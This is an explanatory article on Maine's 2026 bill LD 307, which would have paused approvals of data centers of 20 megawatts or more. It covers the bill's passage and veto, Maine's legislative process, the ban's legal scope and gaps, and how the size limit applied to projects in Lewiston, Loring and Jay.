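# Maine's LD 307: what the 2026 bill to pause large data centers said and how it passed

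## Background on data centers in Maine and how a bill becomes law there

LD 307 was a bill in the Maine Legislature that would have stopped towns and state agencies from approving data centers with a load of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027. It would also have created a Data Center Coordination Council to study the effects of large data centers on electricity bills, the power grid and the environment, with a report due by February 1, 2027. Representative Melanie Sachs, a Democrat from Freeport, sponsored the bill. On April 14, 2026, the House voted 79–62 to enact it, and the Senate followed that evening, 21–13, the Sun Journal reported. No other US state legislature had passed such a measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on April 24 because it had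 no exemption for a project in the town of Jay. Five days later, 72 House members voted to override the veto and 65 voted against. The override needed 92 votes, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026), so the veto stood.

### Data centers, megawatts and load

A data center is a building, or part of one, that mainly houses equipment to process, store and transmit digital information, along with the cooling and other environmental controls that keep the equipment working. This definition closely follows the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, the text that both chambers enacted after one later change to its funding. The definition sets no minimum size, so it can cover both a facility inside a larger building and a campus of several hundred acres. The difference that matters for the grid and the bill is how much electricity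 they use.

The size of a data center is usually measured in megawatts, a unit of power. Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, and one megawatt is a million watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, which is why household bills are in kilowatt-hours. A facility that draws 20 megawatts around the clock for a year (8,760 hours) uses about 175,000 megawatt-hours. A customer's load is the power it draws. A data center's load includes the power used by its computers and cooling systems, plus electrical losses in the building.

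In June 2026, Juliet Homer, an engineer at the federal Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, told the Maine Data Center Advisory Council (2026), the study body that Mills set up after her veto, how much power data centers of different sizes need. A small data center that one organization runs for its own purposes needs 1 to 5 megawatts, about as much as 750 to 3,700 homes. A large one needs 20 to 60 megawatts, roughly as much as 15,000 to 45,000 homes. The "hyperscale" sites of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google typically need more than 100 megawatts, and their biggest campuses need several hundred.

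Artificial intelligence has pushed these figures up because it needs far more computing than ordinary business software. Operators stack servers in frames called racks, and a rack of AI equipment can now draw 50 to 120 kilowatts or more. At 100 kilowatts each, 200 racks would draw 20 megawatts, not counting cooling. The largest sites are for training, the stage at which a model learns from data. Training does not need a quick connection to users, so developers can build wherever they find bulk power and land, as Alex Hubbard of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told the Maine Data Center Advisory Council (2026) in August. Hubbard's colleague Ian Hoffman said data centers used 4.7 percent of US electricity in 2024 and were projected to use 11.8 percent by 2030.

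### Maine in early 2026

Hardly any of this growth had reached Maine. The state had eight data centers in December 2025, all of them small, according to an industry database cited in The Maine Monitor's *Maine treads lightly amid AI data center expansion*. A second database, Baxtel, listed 12 sites in April 2026. The largest in operation was a 3-megawatt facility in Portland (Yaout, 2026, *Maine Set to Become First State to Freeze Large Data Center Construction*), so LD 307 dealt with data centers that had not yet been built.

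Speaking to the Maine Data Center Advisory Council (2026) in July, Hoffman attributed the lack of interest to costly power, distance from fiber-optic cables and population centers, and slow permitting and grid connections. He said Maine's advantages were its cold climate, which makes cooling easier, its water supply and its relatively cheap land. The law firm Foley Hoag is more optimistic about fiber access, pointing to an existing 1,100-mile network that any provider can use.

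Electricity prices were already a concern in Maine. All six New England states rank among the ten most expensive for household electricity. Within that group, Maine's prices rose the most between November 2024 and November 2025, by 10.6 percent, according to The Maine Monitor's *As data centers look to rural New England, Maine considers a moratorium* (2026). Heather Sanborn, Maine's Public Advocate, who represents utility customers, wrote in December 2025 that nothing related to data centers had yet affected the state's prices. The main causes of the increase were volatile natural gas prices and storm cleanup costs.

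Sanborn worried about what might come, in the whole region as much as in Maine. Power plants in the six New England states sell into a shared wholesale market run by the nonprofit ISO New England. If a large new customer arrives without new supply, the market price rises for every buyer. A data center in Massachusetts could therefore raise bills in Portland, and a pause in Maine alone would not have prevented that. A large new customer can also lower bills. Maine's electricity demand has drifted down for two decades, partly because factories closed, which left power lines and substations with spare capacity. A new customer that uses this equipment without forcing expensive upgrades can help pay the equipment's fixed costs.

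That spare capacity largely explains where the proposals appeared. Developers looked at old mills, a former air base and the land beside a closed nuclear plant.

MillCompute wanted to put a $300 million, 24-megawatt AI data center in an empty building in Lewiston's downtown Bates Mill complex. The city administrator signed a non-binding letter of intent in June 2025. Councilors did not see the details until November, and the public got them six days before the vote, according to The Maine Monitor's *The secretive plan for a Maine data center collapsed in 6 days*. The developer asked for a 90 percent tax break over the first ten years. The city expected about 30 jobs, in a complex where a bank's call center had once employed more than 1,000 people. One councilor received over 100 emails and phone calls, only one of which favored the plan. Mainebiz's *Lewiston says ‘no’ to proposed AI data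 and technology center* reports that the council rejected the plan 7–0 on December 16. A few other developers approached the city afterwards. John Blais, the city's acting economic development director, said the city's longer review process and LD 307, then in the Legislature, had scared them away, so the bill was having some effect well before anyone voted to enact it.

The idea in Wiscasset was much bigger and vaguer. A site evaluator from California was interested in about 200 acres of town-owned land near the former Maine Yankee nuclear plant, which ran until 1996 and left behind a substation and high-voltage lines. People discussed a $5 billion development, but residents could not find out how much power or water it would need because the town manager had signed a nondisclosure agreement in August 2025, according to The Maine Monitor's *How a data center derailed $240,000 for affordable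 housing in rural Maine* (2026). On November 4 the selectboard, the town's governing board, paused its review of all proposals for tax-acquired property until it had a process for judging them, according to the Wiscasset Newspaper's *Board nods proposal pause, 5-0*. Later news reports often say the town rejected the data center, although the vote only paused reviews. The evaluator never came back with a plan, and by August 2026 the inquiry was over.

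A third project, in the mill town of Millinocket, had also been withdrawn after local opposition. When legislators took up the bill, a small data center at the former Loring Air Force Base in Limestone was due to open at 2 megawatts, and developers were planning much larger ones in Jay and in Sanford, in southern Maine. Backlash in a couple of towns helped the bill move quickly through the Democratic-controlled Legislature, according to WBUR's *The data center boom meets resistance in Maine* (2026).

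### Who normally approves a data center

A data center developer in Maine needs separate approvals from local government and the state's environmental regulator, rather than a single license. It also arranges its power supply with a utility under state and federal rules. Some of these steps can happen at the same time.

Towns control zoning and building permits because Maine is a "home rule" state, which leaves municipalities broad power over their own affairs. In areas with no municipal government, a state body called the Land Use Planning Commission does this work. How much say a town has depends on the site. Tony McDonald, a partner in the company redeveloping the Jay mill, said in March 2026 that the project needed neither planning board approval nor a zoning change because it would go inside an existing industrial building, the Sun Journal reported. Lewiston and Wiscasset each stopped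 a project without refusing a land-use permit. Lewiston's council had a vote because the developer needed public financing, and Wiscasset owned the land. Either town might have had much less to vote on if the developer had used private money and a suitably zoned building.

The Maine Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) handles most of the state permits. The broadest is the Site Location of Development Act permit, which a project needs if it disturbs more than 20 acres or creates more than three acres of hard surface such as roofs, gravel and pavement. The review covers stormwater, noise, groundwater and wildlife habitat. A project that reuses an old mill may stay below both thresholds. Separate permits cover wastewater discharges, air emissions, large groundwater wells, and work in or near wetlands. The public can comment on any application, and opponents can appeal the DEP's decisions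 to the Board of Environmental Protection or challenge them in court.

Very large electricity users usually connect directly to the high-voltage transmission system, which is mainly under federal regulation. ISO New England runs that system but has no authority over where anyone builds. The Maine Public Utilities Commission (PUC), which regulates the state's electric utilities and their rates, has authority over a data center as a large utility customer. Its chair, Philip Bartlett, told the Maine Data Center Advisory Council in July that the PUC sets the terms on which a utility provides service, reviews certain transmission upgrades that a large load makes necessary, and designs the rates that determine who pays. These powers affect the connection and its cost more than the building itself. For projects above its size limit, LD 307 would have blocked the municipal and state steps in this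 process until the bill's end date.

### How a bill becomes law in Maine

The Legislature has a 151-seat House and a 35-seat Senate. Nearly every bill goes first to a joint committee of three senators and ten representatives, in this case the Energy, Utilities and Technology Committee. The committee holds a public hearing and then one or more work sessions, where members amend the bill and vote on a recommendation. An amendment can replace the entire text, as happened with LD 307. The Maine Legislature's *Follow A Bill Through the Legislature* describes the recommendation, called the committee report, as often the most important influence on a bill's fate. A divided committee can issue two or more reports with different recommendations, and sometimes different versions of the bill, and the full chambers choose among them. If the bill affects state finances, nonpartisan staff attach an estimate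 called a fiscal note. LD 307 came out of committee with a one-time cost of $95,000 for its council.

On the floor, the chamber where the bill began votes first on which committee report to accept. Members adopt the committee's amendment and can offer others at a second reading, usually on the next legislative day. They then vote on whether to pass the bill "to be engrossed", which means staff will print it and its adopted amendments as one document. The other chamber follows the same steps, and the two must agree on the same text.

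After engrossment settles a bill's wording, the House and then the Senate must still hold a final vote, called enactment. News reports tend to call any of these votes "passage". For example, Yaout wrote on April 4 that the House had passed LD 307 the month before, although the bill's last enactment vote was still ten days away.

Most bills need a simple majority at enactment. An emergency bill, which has a clause that lets it take effect at once, needs two-thirds of all elected members in each chamber, or 101 votes in the House. Ordinary laws take effect 90 days after the Legislature adjourns.

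After the House enacts a bill that spends from the General Fund, the state's main account, the Senate places the bill on the Special Appropriations Table and holds it there until late in the session. The Appropriations Committee and legislative leaders then decide which of the waiting bills the state can afford. A bill with a majority in both chambers can fail at this stage for lack of money. If the Senate amends a bill as it comes off the table, the House has to vote again.

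An enacted bill goes to the governor, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If the governor does neither while the Legislature is in session, the bill becomes law without a signature. A vetoed bill returns to the chamber where it started, which for LD 307 was the House. Overriding the veto requires the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting in each chamber. On April 14, LD 307 received 79 votes in favor in the House and 21 in the Senate. With the same number of members voting, an override would have required 94 votes in the House and 23 in the Senate.

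## Writing the ban on approvals

One sentence of LD 307 would have barred municipalities, state agencies and quasi-independent state entities from accepting applications for data centers with a load of 20 megawatts or more, or giving one "a permit, certificate or other approval", until November 1, 2027. The ban covered the development, construction and operation of these data centers. The rest of section 1 of Committee Amendment A, the text that the Maine Legislature enacted, defined "data center" and set the section to be repealed on the day the ban ended.

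The sentence restricted public bodies and placed no duty on developers. In a press release on the day of the final votes, Maine House Democrats called the measure a pause on "the construction of data centers", but section 1 did not prohibit construction or set a penalty for it. The draft that Sachs brought to the committee on February 12 may have been broader, since The Maine Monitor described it as pausing the building, permitting and establishment of data centers. The final wording would have stalled a project only if it still needed an approval from one of the listed bodies.

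### Which public bodies and which buildings

A town could not have approved a large data center, even if its residents wanted one, because the ban applied "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary", a phrase drafters use to make a new law prevail over older ones that conflict with it. The ban would have overridden towns' usual permitting powers and any state deadline for acting on an application. Towns could still have set tighter limits. Bangor was already pursuing a local ban in April, according to the Sun Journal.

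"Any agency of the State" plainly covered the DEP, the PUC and the Land Use Planning Commission. Committee Amendment A did not define the less familiar term "quasi-independent state entity," but the Maine Legislature's *§12021. Definitions* does. There it means an independent board, commission or agency that the Legislature created for governmental purposes and that gets revenue from state or federal taxes or fees. The same section lists 24 organizations subject to its rules, including the Finance Authority of Maine, which lends to businesses, and the Loring Development Authority, which redevelops the former air base in Limestone. The definition formally applies only to its own part of the statutes, but a court would probably have used it to interpret the amendment.

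The ban's wording may not have covered local water and sewer districts. Maine law usually calls these districts "quasi-municipal". The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, the rival text, used that term, but Committee Amendment A did not. A court might have had to decide whether a district could still agree to connect a large data center to its pipes.

The bill's definition of a data center came almost word for word from a federal law that Congress wrote in 2007 for a voluntary energy efficiency program, now in the U.S. Code as *§ 17112. Energy efficiency for data center buildings*. The definition's exact boundaries mattered little for that program, but in Maine they would have decided whether a ban applied. A facility had to "primarily" contain computing equipment, and neither law has a test for this, such as floor area, cost or electricity use. A factory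 with a server room clearly did not meet the definition. It was less clear whether a mixed site did, such as the Sanford proposal, an industrial campus with a data center and its own power generation. The definition did include a data center inside a larger structure, so a developer could not have avoided the ban just by putting other businesses in the same building.

The ban applied regardless of what a data center's computers were used for. On February 5, Sachs (2026), in *Testimony of Representative Melanie Sachs introducing LD 307*, presented the bill as a resolve to create an "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Coordination Council", with no pause attached. The final text dropped "artificial intelligence" from the name and covered data centers of every kind. "We're just getting caught up in this big dragnet," McDonald, the Jay developer, told the Sun Journal. McDonald objected that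 an 82-megawatt project there was very different from the hyperscale sites that power AI, but the definition made no exception for that difference.

### Why the ban covered applications as well as permits

If the ban had only stopped agencies from issuing permits, developers could easily have planned around it. They could have applied during the pause, had agencies review their applications, and received approvals on November 1, 2027. Those projects might also have escaped any new rules lawmakers adopted in the meantime, which would have undercut the reason for the pause.

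Two older laws created this risk. Under the Maine Legislature's *§302. Construction and effect of repealing and amending Acts*, a new law does not normally affect proceedings already pending when it passes. A permit application becomes pending once the reviewing authority has done at least one "substantive review", a check of whether it meets the criteria for approval.

The DEP's procedure can lock in the rules for an application even earlier. Under the Maine Legislature's *§344. Processing of applications*, the department applies the substantive rules in force on the date it finds an application complete for processing. An application is complete if the applicant has filled out the form properly and supplied something for each item. If LD 307 had stopped only permits, a developer could have filed in 2026 and kept that year's rules for a data center approved in late 2027. A ban on accepting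 applications as well would have prevented any new application from locking in the old rules.

The ban did not fit perfectly with the law that treats an application to the DEP as accepted if the department does not mail a written answer within 15 working days of receiving it. The "notwithstanding" phrase should have overridden that deadline, though the department would have been safer returning each application with a written explanation. Section 1 also did not define "accept," which is a formal decision at the DEP but at a town office could mean simply taking the papers.

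On March 10, 2026, while the bill was before the Legislature, Maine's highest court clarified when an application is pending. Two companies had applied for licenses to grow medical cannabis in Scarborough. Town staff vetted the applications and put them on the town council's agenda for September 4, 2024. That evening the council first voted to require a 1,000-foot setback between such facilities and homes, which the companies could not meet, and then gave the applications a first reading. In *Shark Tank Strategies, LLC v. Town of Scarborough*, Justice Connors (2026), writing for the court, held that the applications were not pending because the council had not begun to judge them against the approval criteria before it voted on the setback. Neither filing an application nor a check that the paperwork is complete protects the applicant from a change in the law.

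Under that ruling, LD 307 would have barred an agency from issuing a permit for any application it had accepted but not yet reviewed on its merits. It is less clear whether the ban would have covered applications already under substantive review. As Connors noted, a new law overrides section 302 only if it has "clear and unequivocal language" applying it to pending proceedings. Lawyers for the state could have cited the "notwithstanding" phrase and the flat ban on issuing permits. But other Maine laws have been much more explicit. For example, a 2021 ballot measure aimed at a power line applied "notwithstanding Title 1, section 302" and had a retroactive date, according to Chief Justice Stanfill's 2022 opinion in *NECEC Transmission LLC v. Bureau of Parks and Lands*. LD 307 had neither, so a developer whose application was well into review would probably have had the better argument.

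### Permits already issued

Section 1 did not revoke or suspend any permit, so a developer that already had every approval it needed could have kept building. A DEP license generally takes effect when the commissioner signs it, so a signed license would have counted as issued even if opponents were appealing it.

The bill created more difficulty for a project with only some of its permits, mainly because the ban included approvals for "operation". The Jay project had several permits when Mills vetoed the bill, New England Business Media reported. McDonald told the Sun Journal that the team could begin construction with the permits it had but would need others afterward: "I don't have the permits to end." If construction had run past November 1, 2027, McDonald could have applied for the last permits after the pause, under whatever rules then existed. Investors would have had to fund the building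 without knowing those rules.

Developers in this position could have tried to claim a "vested right" to finish. This is a right that has become secure enough that a later law cannot take it away. The leading Maine case is about the New England Clean Energy Connect, a transmission line from the Quebec border to Lewiston. The state had approved the line and construction was under way when voters passed the 2021 ballot measure to stop it. By then the developer had spent nearly $450 million, about 43 percent of the projected cost. Stanfill set out three conditions for a vested right in a large infrastructure project:

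- The developer has a valid, final permit that is no longer open to court review.
- The law changes in a way that would eliminate or substantially limit the right to do what the permit allows.
- Before the change, the developer spent substantial sums in good faith in reliance on the permit, on a schedule that it did not create or speed up to support a legal claim.

A jury later decided unanimously that the developer had met this standard, according to *Due Process, Retroactive Laws, and Vested Rights in Development Projects*, a National Law Review article by one of the developer's lawyers.

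The case would have given Jay only limited help, so McDonald had good reason to worry. The court considered only the permit that the ballot measure had undermined, and said the developer still had to obtain any others it needed. By the same reasoning, the owner of a partly permitted data center could have had a protected right to do the work its existing permits allowed, but no right to the permits it still lacked.

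Even a fully permitted project might have needed further approval from the state. Under the DEP's procedure, an "application" includes a request to renew, amend or transfer a permit, or to confirm that the holder has met one of the permit's conditions. If a court had read the word the same way in LD 307, the owner of a large data center could not have transferred its DEP permit to a buyer during the pause, or had the permit amended for a new design. But the DEP's definition applies only to its own section of the law, so it was uncertain whether a court would have read LD 307 that way.

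### Expansions and work that needs no permit

The ban had no separate rule for a small data center that grows past 20 megawatts. At the former Loring base, the developer LiquidCool Solutions had an agreement with the utility Versant Power for 24 megawatts on top of its first 2, and LiquidCool's vice chair, Herb Zien, had spoken of expanding to as much as 50 megawatts, according to The County's *Maine’s proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring*.

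The first phase was far below the limit, so the ban would not have applied to it. If the company had then needed a permit to expand to 26 megawatts, the agency would have had to refuse. But if it could have added servers and power in the same building without new approval, section 1 would not have stopped it. The agreement with Versant was a utility's promise to supply power, and the ban did not cover investor-owned utilities. The company was prepared to stay within the limit anyway, and Zien said in March, "We can live with that, I think."

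This explains why accounts of Loring conflict. Sachs said the bill would let the project continue, while Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026) listed it among the developments the ban would stymie. Sachs was right about the first phase, but the ban could have prevented the larger project.

A new data center could in theory have avoided the pause in the same way. Jay officials, like McDonald, said the project there needed no local approval, according to Ground News' *Proposed Jay data center would not require local approval under plan* (2026). A developer who found a suitable industrial building and stayed below the thresholds for state permits would have had nothing to apply for. This gap was probably narrow, because a site drawing 20 megawatts or more is likely to need some approval, such as an air emissions license for its backup generators.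 Even the Jay developer expected to need more permits.

Courts might also have had to decide when an approval was "for" a data center. For example, a town could have approved an empty warehouse that the owner later filled with servers. The PUC issues certificates for major transmission lines, and if a new line would mainly serve one data center, opponents could have argued that its certificate was an approval for the data center's development. That argument would have been much weaker for a line that served a whole region.

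### Federal approvals and state subsidies

Section 1 applied only to Maine's state and local bodies, so federal agencies could have continued to issue approvals. In Eastport, DeepGreen Holdings wants to build an underwater data center powered by tidal energy. According to Common Dreams, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission accepted a 48-month preliminary permit that allows engineering and environmental studies for the project but no construction. LD 307 could not have blocked that permit, whatever the project's size.

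Federal approval is rarely enough by itself, however. The law firm Pierce Atwood's *Maine Permitting Checklist* includes a state water quality certificate under section 401 of the federal Clean Water Act, which projects may need before they can get a federal permit for work that could discharge into rivers, wetlands or the sea. The state could not have issued this certificate for a data center of 20 megawatts or more during the pause.

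Section 1 did not mention subsidies. The best argument that the ban covered them was that the bill used the phrase "other approval" and bound quasi-independent entities. One of these, the Finance Authority of Maine, mostly approves loans and other financing. The same argument could have applied to a town council voting on a tax break, as Lewiston's council was asked to vote on one for a 24-megawatt project.

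The argument that the ban on approvals did not cover financial incentives is stronger. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, and permits and certificates are permissions rather than payments. Committee Amendment B had a separate ban on state financial incentives, which would have been largely unnecessary if the ban on approvals already covered them. Lawmakers also addressed tax benefits in another bill, LD 713, which they sent to Mills on the same day as LD 307. That bill would have made data centers that began operating after July ineligible for two state business tax programs, the Sun Journal reported. A large project could therefore probably have received public money during the pause, even though it could not get a permit.

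### How long the pause would have lasted

The end date changed twice. The February 12 draft would have kept the pause in place until July 1, 2028, through the 2027 and 2028 legislative sessions. By the committee's March 5 vote, the pause was to end 90 days after the next Legislature finished its first session. Sachs expected that date to fall around October 2027, the Sun Journal reported. The version that went to the full Legislature later in March set a fixed date of November 1, 2027.

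The 90-day version matched the usual delay before new laws take effect, so the pause would have lasted until any new data center rules from that session began. But a special session could have left a gap between the pause and the rules. In 2025, lawmakers ended their first regular session on March 21 and held a special session that lasted until June 25, according to the Maine Legislature. Laws from the regular session took effect on June 20, and those from the special session on September 24. On a similar schedule in 2027, the pause could have ended in June, three months before rules passed in the special session took effect.

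A fixed date avoided that problem and gave towns and developers a day to plan around. It also left some room for delay. The Legislature's next first session has a statutory adjournment date of June 16, 2027, and 90 days after that is September 14, about seven weeks before November 1. The section repealed itself, so the pause would have ended without a vote, and lawmakers would have had to pass another law to extend it.

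The ban's start date depended on when the 2026 session ended, because LD 307 had no emergency preamble and could not have taken effect as soon as the governor signed it. Another bill from the same committee, on sales of solar equipment, was an emergency measure and took effect on March 19, according to the Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026). An emergency version of LD 307 would have needed 22 more House votes than the bill received. The Legislature adjourned on April 29, 2026, and its ordinary laws took effect on July 29. A ban from that day until November 1, 2027, would have lasted 460 days, or just over 15 months.

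| Version | End date | Length from July 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 12 draft | July 1, 2028 | 703 days, about 23 months |
| March 5 committee vote | September 14, 2027, if the session ended on schedule | 412 days, about 13½ months |
| Committee Amendment A | November 1, 2027 | 460 days, about 15 months |

Many accounts, including New England Public Media (2026) and the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Maine Could Ban New Data Centers*, describe a longer pause of 18 months. That is about right counting from the enactment votes on April 14, but the ban would not have taken effect until three and a half months later. The difference might not have mattered much to a developer just starting out, since a large project would have been unlikely to get all its permits by late July.

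Projects further along could have used the time before July 29, when towns and agencies could still have accepted applications and issued permits. Section 1 would not have canceled those permits. An application still under review on July 29 would have been less secure. In the Scarborough case, Connors held that the review must begin before the vote to change the law, so a review that began after LD 307 passed might not have protected the applicant. But that case was about a town ordinance, and some of the court's earlier decisions had used the date a law took effect. A developer whose review began between April and July could have asked the court to use that date instead.

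## Setting the size limit at 20 megawatts

The pause would have applied only to a data center "with a load of 20 megawatts or more". Towns and state agencies could have kept approving anything smaller. The bill's definition of a data center had no minimum size, so without this limit the pause would have covered a bank's server building as well as a large AI campus.

### Why the bill left smaller facilities alone

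The bill Sachs presented on February 5 did not include a ban, so it had no size limit. She told the committee that the "scale and load profile" of AI data centers could be unlike those of traditional commercial or industrial customers, and that the state should work out in advance how to keep existing customers from paying for them. The ban she proposed a week later already had the 20-megawatt limit. She said data centers in other states had affected the grid and the environment and that she wanted to take "a proactive approach", according to Bangor Daily News (2026). These were reasons for pausing large projects, but they did not explain why the limit was 20 megawatts.

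Sachs's most specific reason for leaving smaller facilities out was the Loring project in Limestone. In an email on February 13 she described the bill as "designed not to discourage known projects like Loring". In April she wrote that Loring was "able to move forward within the 20-mw limit", according to IT Brew's *Maine's data center moratorium suspends large projects* (2026). She also told WBUR (2026), "It's not that there's no place for data centers in Maine," though she thought nobody had yet shown that the tradeoffs would benefit ratepayers or local economies.

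Neither Sachs's testimony nor the reported debate explains why the limit was 20 megawatts rather than 10 or 50. A few further reasons seem likely, but they are inferences.

Every data center operating in Maine was below 20 megawatts, so the limit kept the ban from applying to them. The ban covered approvals for "operation" as well as construction, so without a size limit, the owner of an existing data center might have been unable to get a permit for a new backup generator.

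Smaller facilities also tend to connect to existing local distribution systems and need less electrical work, John Crossley, a partner at the law firm K&L Gates, told Construction Dive. They are therefore less likely to require the expensive grid upgrades that can raise other customers' bills.

The 20-megawatt limit may have come from a federal proposal. Federal regulators were proposing the same threshold for their own rules on large electricity users, according to *Proposed data center consumer protection regulations need tightening, OPC tells state regulators*, from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel. Sachs has not said that she borrowed the number.

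She probably did not choose the limit to cover the projects in Jay and Sanford. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *AI Data Center Resistance* (2026), she said her committee had heard that no data centers were coming to Maine, and that several projects "surfaced" only after she submitted the bill. But the 24-megawatt plan that Lewiston rejected in December was public knowledge. A 20-megawatt limit would have stopped a second attempt at that project, which a 25-megawatt limit would have allowed.

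### How much electricity 20 megawatts is

A data center drawing a constant 20 megawatts would use 175,200 megawatt-hours of electricity a year (20 megawatts × 8,760 hours). One that peaks at 20 megawatts would use somewhat less, because its equipment does not all run at full power all the time. But data centers come closer to constant use than most electricity customers do.

Maine's homes and businesses buy roughly 11 to 12 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year. One data center running constantly at the 20-megawatt limit would add about 1.5 percent to that.

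The Maine Monitor described 20 megawatts as enough to power more than 16,000 homes. That is almost 11,000 kilowatt-hours per home each year, close to the national average. Maine households typically use less, around 6,600 to 7,200 kilowatt-hours a year, so the same electricity would supply about 25,000 of them.

Twenty megawatts is less than a tenth of 1 percent of New England's peak demand, which is around 25,000 megawatts. That estimate comes from Inside Climate News' *Maine Presses Pause on Large Data Centers*, which put demand from U.S. data centers at more than 50 gigawatts in 2025, about double the region's peak. A single data center at the limit would hardly change the wholesale price that Mainers share with five other states. It could still raise local customers' bills if the utility had to build a new line or substation for it and they had to help pay.

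### The limit applied to projects in Maine

The table applies the limit to three sites. The figures for Portland and Lewiston come from Yaout, and those for Loring come from its developer.

| Site | Power | Energy in a year of constant use | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 Cumberland, Portland (operating) | 3 MW | 26,280 MWh | No |
| Bates Mill, Lewiston (withdrawn) | 24 MW | 210,240 MWh | Yes |
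| Loring, with the power already in the building | 2 MW | 17,520 MWh | No |
| Loring, with the extra power Versant promised | 26 MW | 227,760 MWh | Yes |
| Loring, at the largest size discussed | 50 MW | 438,000 MWh | Yes |

The Portland facility, the largest in operation, could have grown more than sixfold before reaching the 20-megawatt limit. The Lewiston developer would have had to cut its plan by just over a sixth to get below the limit.

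Loring was the hardest case because its developer planned to start well below the limit and then pass it. LiquidCool Solutions leases a 115,000-square-foot warehouse on the former base, where it planned to rent server space to other companies. Its cooling system immerses the servers in fluid and, according to the company, uses no water. Yaout lists the project's opening size at 5 megawatts, while Herb Zien, the company's vice chair, put it at 2.

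Zien told the news site Daily Yonder in February that the site in Limestone could "easily become 26 megawatts in a couple of years". He hoped the state would grant a waiver, since the servers would need no cooling water and the extra electricity would come from existing power plants with spare capacity. Committee Amendment A had no waivers. Zien wrote that without one, the company would limit its demand to 20 megawatts. It would have had to stay slightly below that, because the ban covered a load of exactly 20 megawatts. Many news reports wrongly described the ban as covering data centers "larger than" 20 megawatts.

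The limit might not have delayed the project much on Zien's schedule. A couple of years from February 2026 is early 2028, a few months after the pause was due to end. This may be why he said in March that the company could live with the limit.

But the limit had already become an issue as the company tried to complete its financing, Zien told The County in the same March interview. He expected to have the financing within a month if the bill stayed as it was, and to open about six months later, but he warned that "nothing is 100% until the money is in the bank". Investors presumably cared how much server space the site could eventually rent out, as well as how much it would have at opening, so the limit may have made even the first phase harder to finance.

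A 20-megawatt limit was an odd choice if the only aim was to spare Loring, because a 30-megawatt limit would have covered all the power the company had arranged with Versant.

### What counted as load

Committee Amendment A did not define "load," and an official applying the ban would have needed more than the word's ordinary meaning.

One uncertainty was whether the 20-megawatt limit applied to peak or average power demand. A data center that peaks at 24 megawatts and averages 17 would exceed the limit only if it applied to peak demand. Peak is the more natural reading, since utilities have to build lines and substations to handle the highest demand.

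The bill also left unclear whether "load" included electricity that a data center generated itself. The Sanford proposal, at 100 to 300 megawatts, included natural gas generation on the site. If load meant only power from the grid, a data center that supplied all its own electricity would have had no load, and the ban would not have applied to it. Lawmakers on both sides talked about Sanford as a project the bill would stop, so they probably meant total use. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, uses clearer wording. It recommends that states review any data center project that uses, plans to use or is able to use 20 megawatts or more, expressly including "behind-the-meter" energy, which is power a site gets without taking it from the grid.

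A proposed data center also has no load yet, so officials would have had to rely on a forecast. Committee Amendment A did not specify whether that forecast should cover the first phase or the finished site.

The rival text, Committee Amendment B, dealt with some of this. It replaced "load" with "electric demand", which it defined as a data center's "projected or current electricity usage". Officials had to calculate this from the combined load at "a single site or contiguous parcels under common ownership or control". The calculation therefore included future phases and any second building on such an adjoining parcel.

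The definition still left unclear whether demand meant peak or average use. Demand probably included electricity generated on site. A separate clause let a data center with an exemption order increase its demand later, with the PUC's approval, as long as it received no more than 100 megawatts "through the facilities of a transmission and distribution utility". That phrase would have been unnecessary if demand meant only grid power.

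#### A 30-megawatt project in two halves

Suppose a developer wants to build a 30-megawatt data center during the pause and divides it into two halves of 15 megawatts.

| How the developer divides it | Committee Amendment A | Committee Amendment B |
|---|---|---|
| Two phases of one building | First phase probably allowed, second blocked | Both blocked |
| Two buildings on adjoining lots with one owner | Unclear | Both blocked |
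| Two buildings on adjoining lots, owned by two companies with the same parent | Unclear, but easier for the developer to defend | Both blocked |
| Two sites several miles apart with one owner | Both allowed | Both allowed |

Under Committee Amendment A, a developer planning a 30-megawatt data center in two phases could have applied for 15 megawatts and left the rest for later. A town that knew about the full plan might have refused the first permit because it was for part of a 30-megawatt data center, but the text did not clearly require it to. The second phase would have brought the building's load to 30 megawatts, so if the expansion needed a permit, the town could not have issued one until the pause ended. Under Committee Amendment B, the projected 30 megawatts would have counted from the start, so neither phase could have received a permit unless the PUC issued an exemption order.

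Under Committee Amendment A, whether two 15-megawatt buildings exceeded the limit would have depended on whether they counted as one data center or two. The definition said a data center could be "a freestanding structure", which would have helped a developer argue that each building was a separate data center. An agency could have replied that two buildings with the same owner and a shared substation were one facility. Putting each building in a different company's name would have strengthened the developer's argument, but it would not have helped under Committee Amendment B, because a parent company that controls both owners has common control of the land.

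Committee Amendment B had gaps too. It would not have combined two sites in different parts of a town, or two neighboring data centers with unrelated owners. A developer could also have argued that lots on opposite sides of a public road were not contiguous.

Crossley thought a fixed limit would encourage this kind of maneuvering. He said a developer whose project outgrew 20 megawatts would either stop or "split the campus across parcels, phases or entities". Splitting the project would add cost, complicate financing and lead to avoidable fights over permits.

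Setting up extra companies would rarely have been worth the trouble for a pause of about 15 months. Building in phases was more realistic, since developers often build large data centers that way. A developer planning 100 megawatts could have applied for a 19-megawatt first phase in 2026 and for the rest in November 2027. The state would then have had a large data center partly under way before it had written any rules for one, which the pause was supposed to prevent.

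### Limits used elsewhere

Some jurisdictions set limits by floor area or other measures instead of megawatts, according to Beveridge & Diamond. Floor area is easy to check on a building plan, but it is a poor guide to electricity use. The same warehouse at Loring, for example, could hold a 2-megawatt data center or a 26-megawatt one.

Maine had used a percentage the year before. A 2025 law, LD 912, lets certain power suppliers on commercial or industrial sites avoid regulation as utilities only if they are north of the town of Chester and use no more than 25 percent of their "nameplate capacity" for data centers on the site, according to a Maine Legislature summary. Nameplate capacity is the most a power plant is designed to produce. A 40-megawatt plant could supply 10 megawatts to data centers, and a 200-megawatt plant could supply 50. This limit keeps most of a plant's capacity for other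 uses but does not cap the size of a data center.

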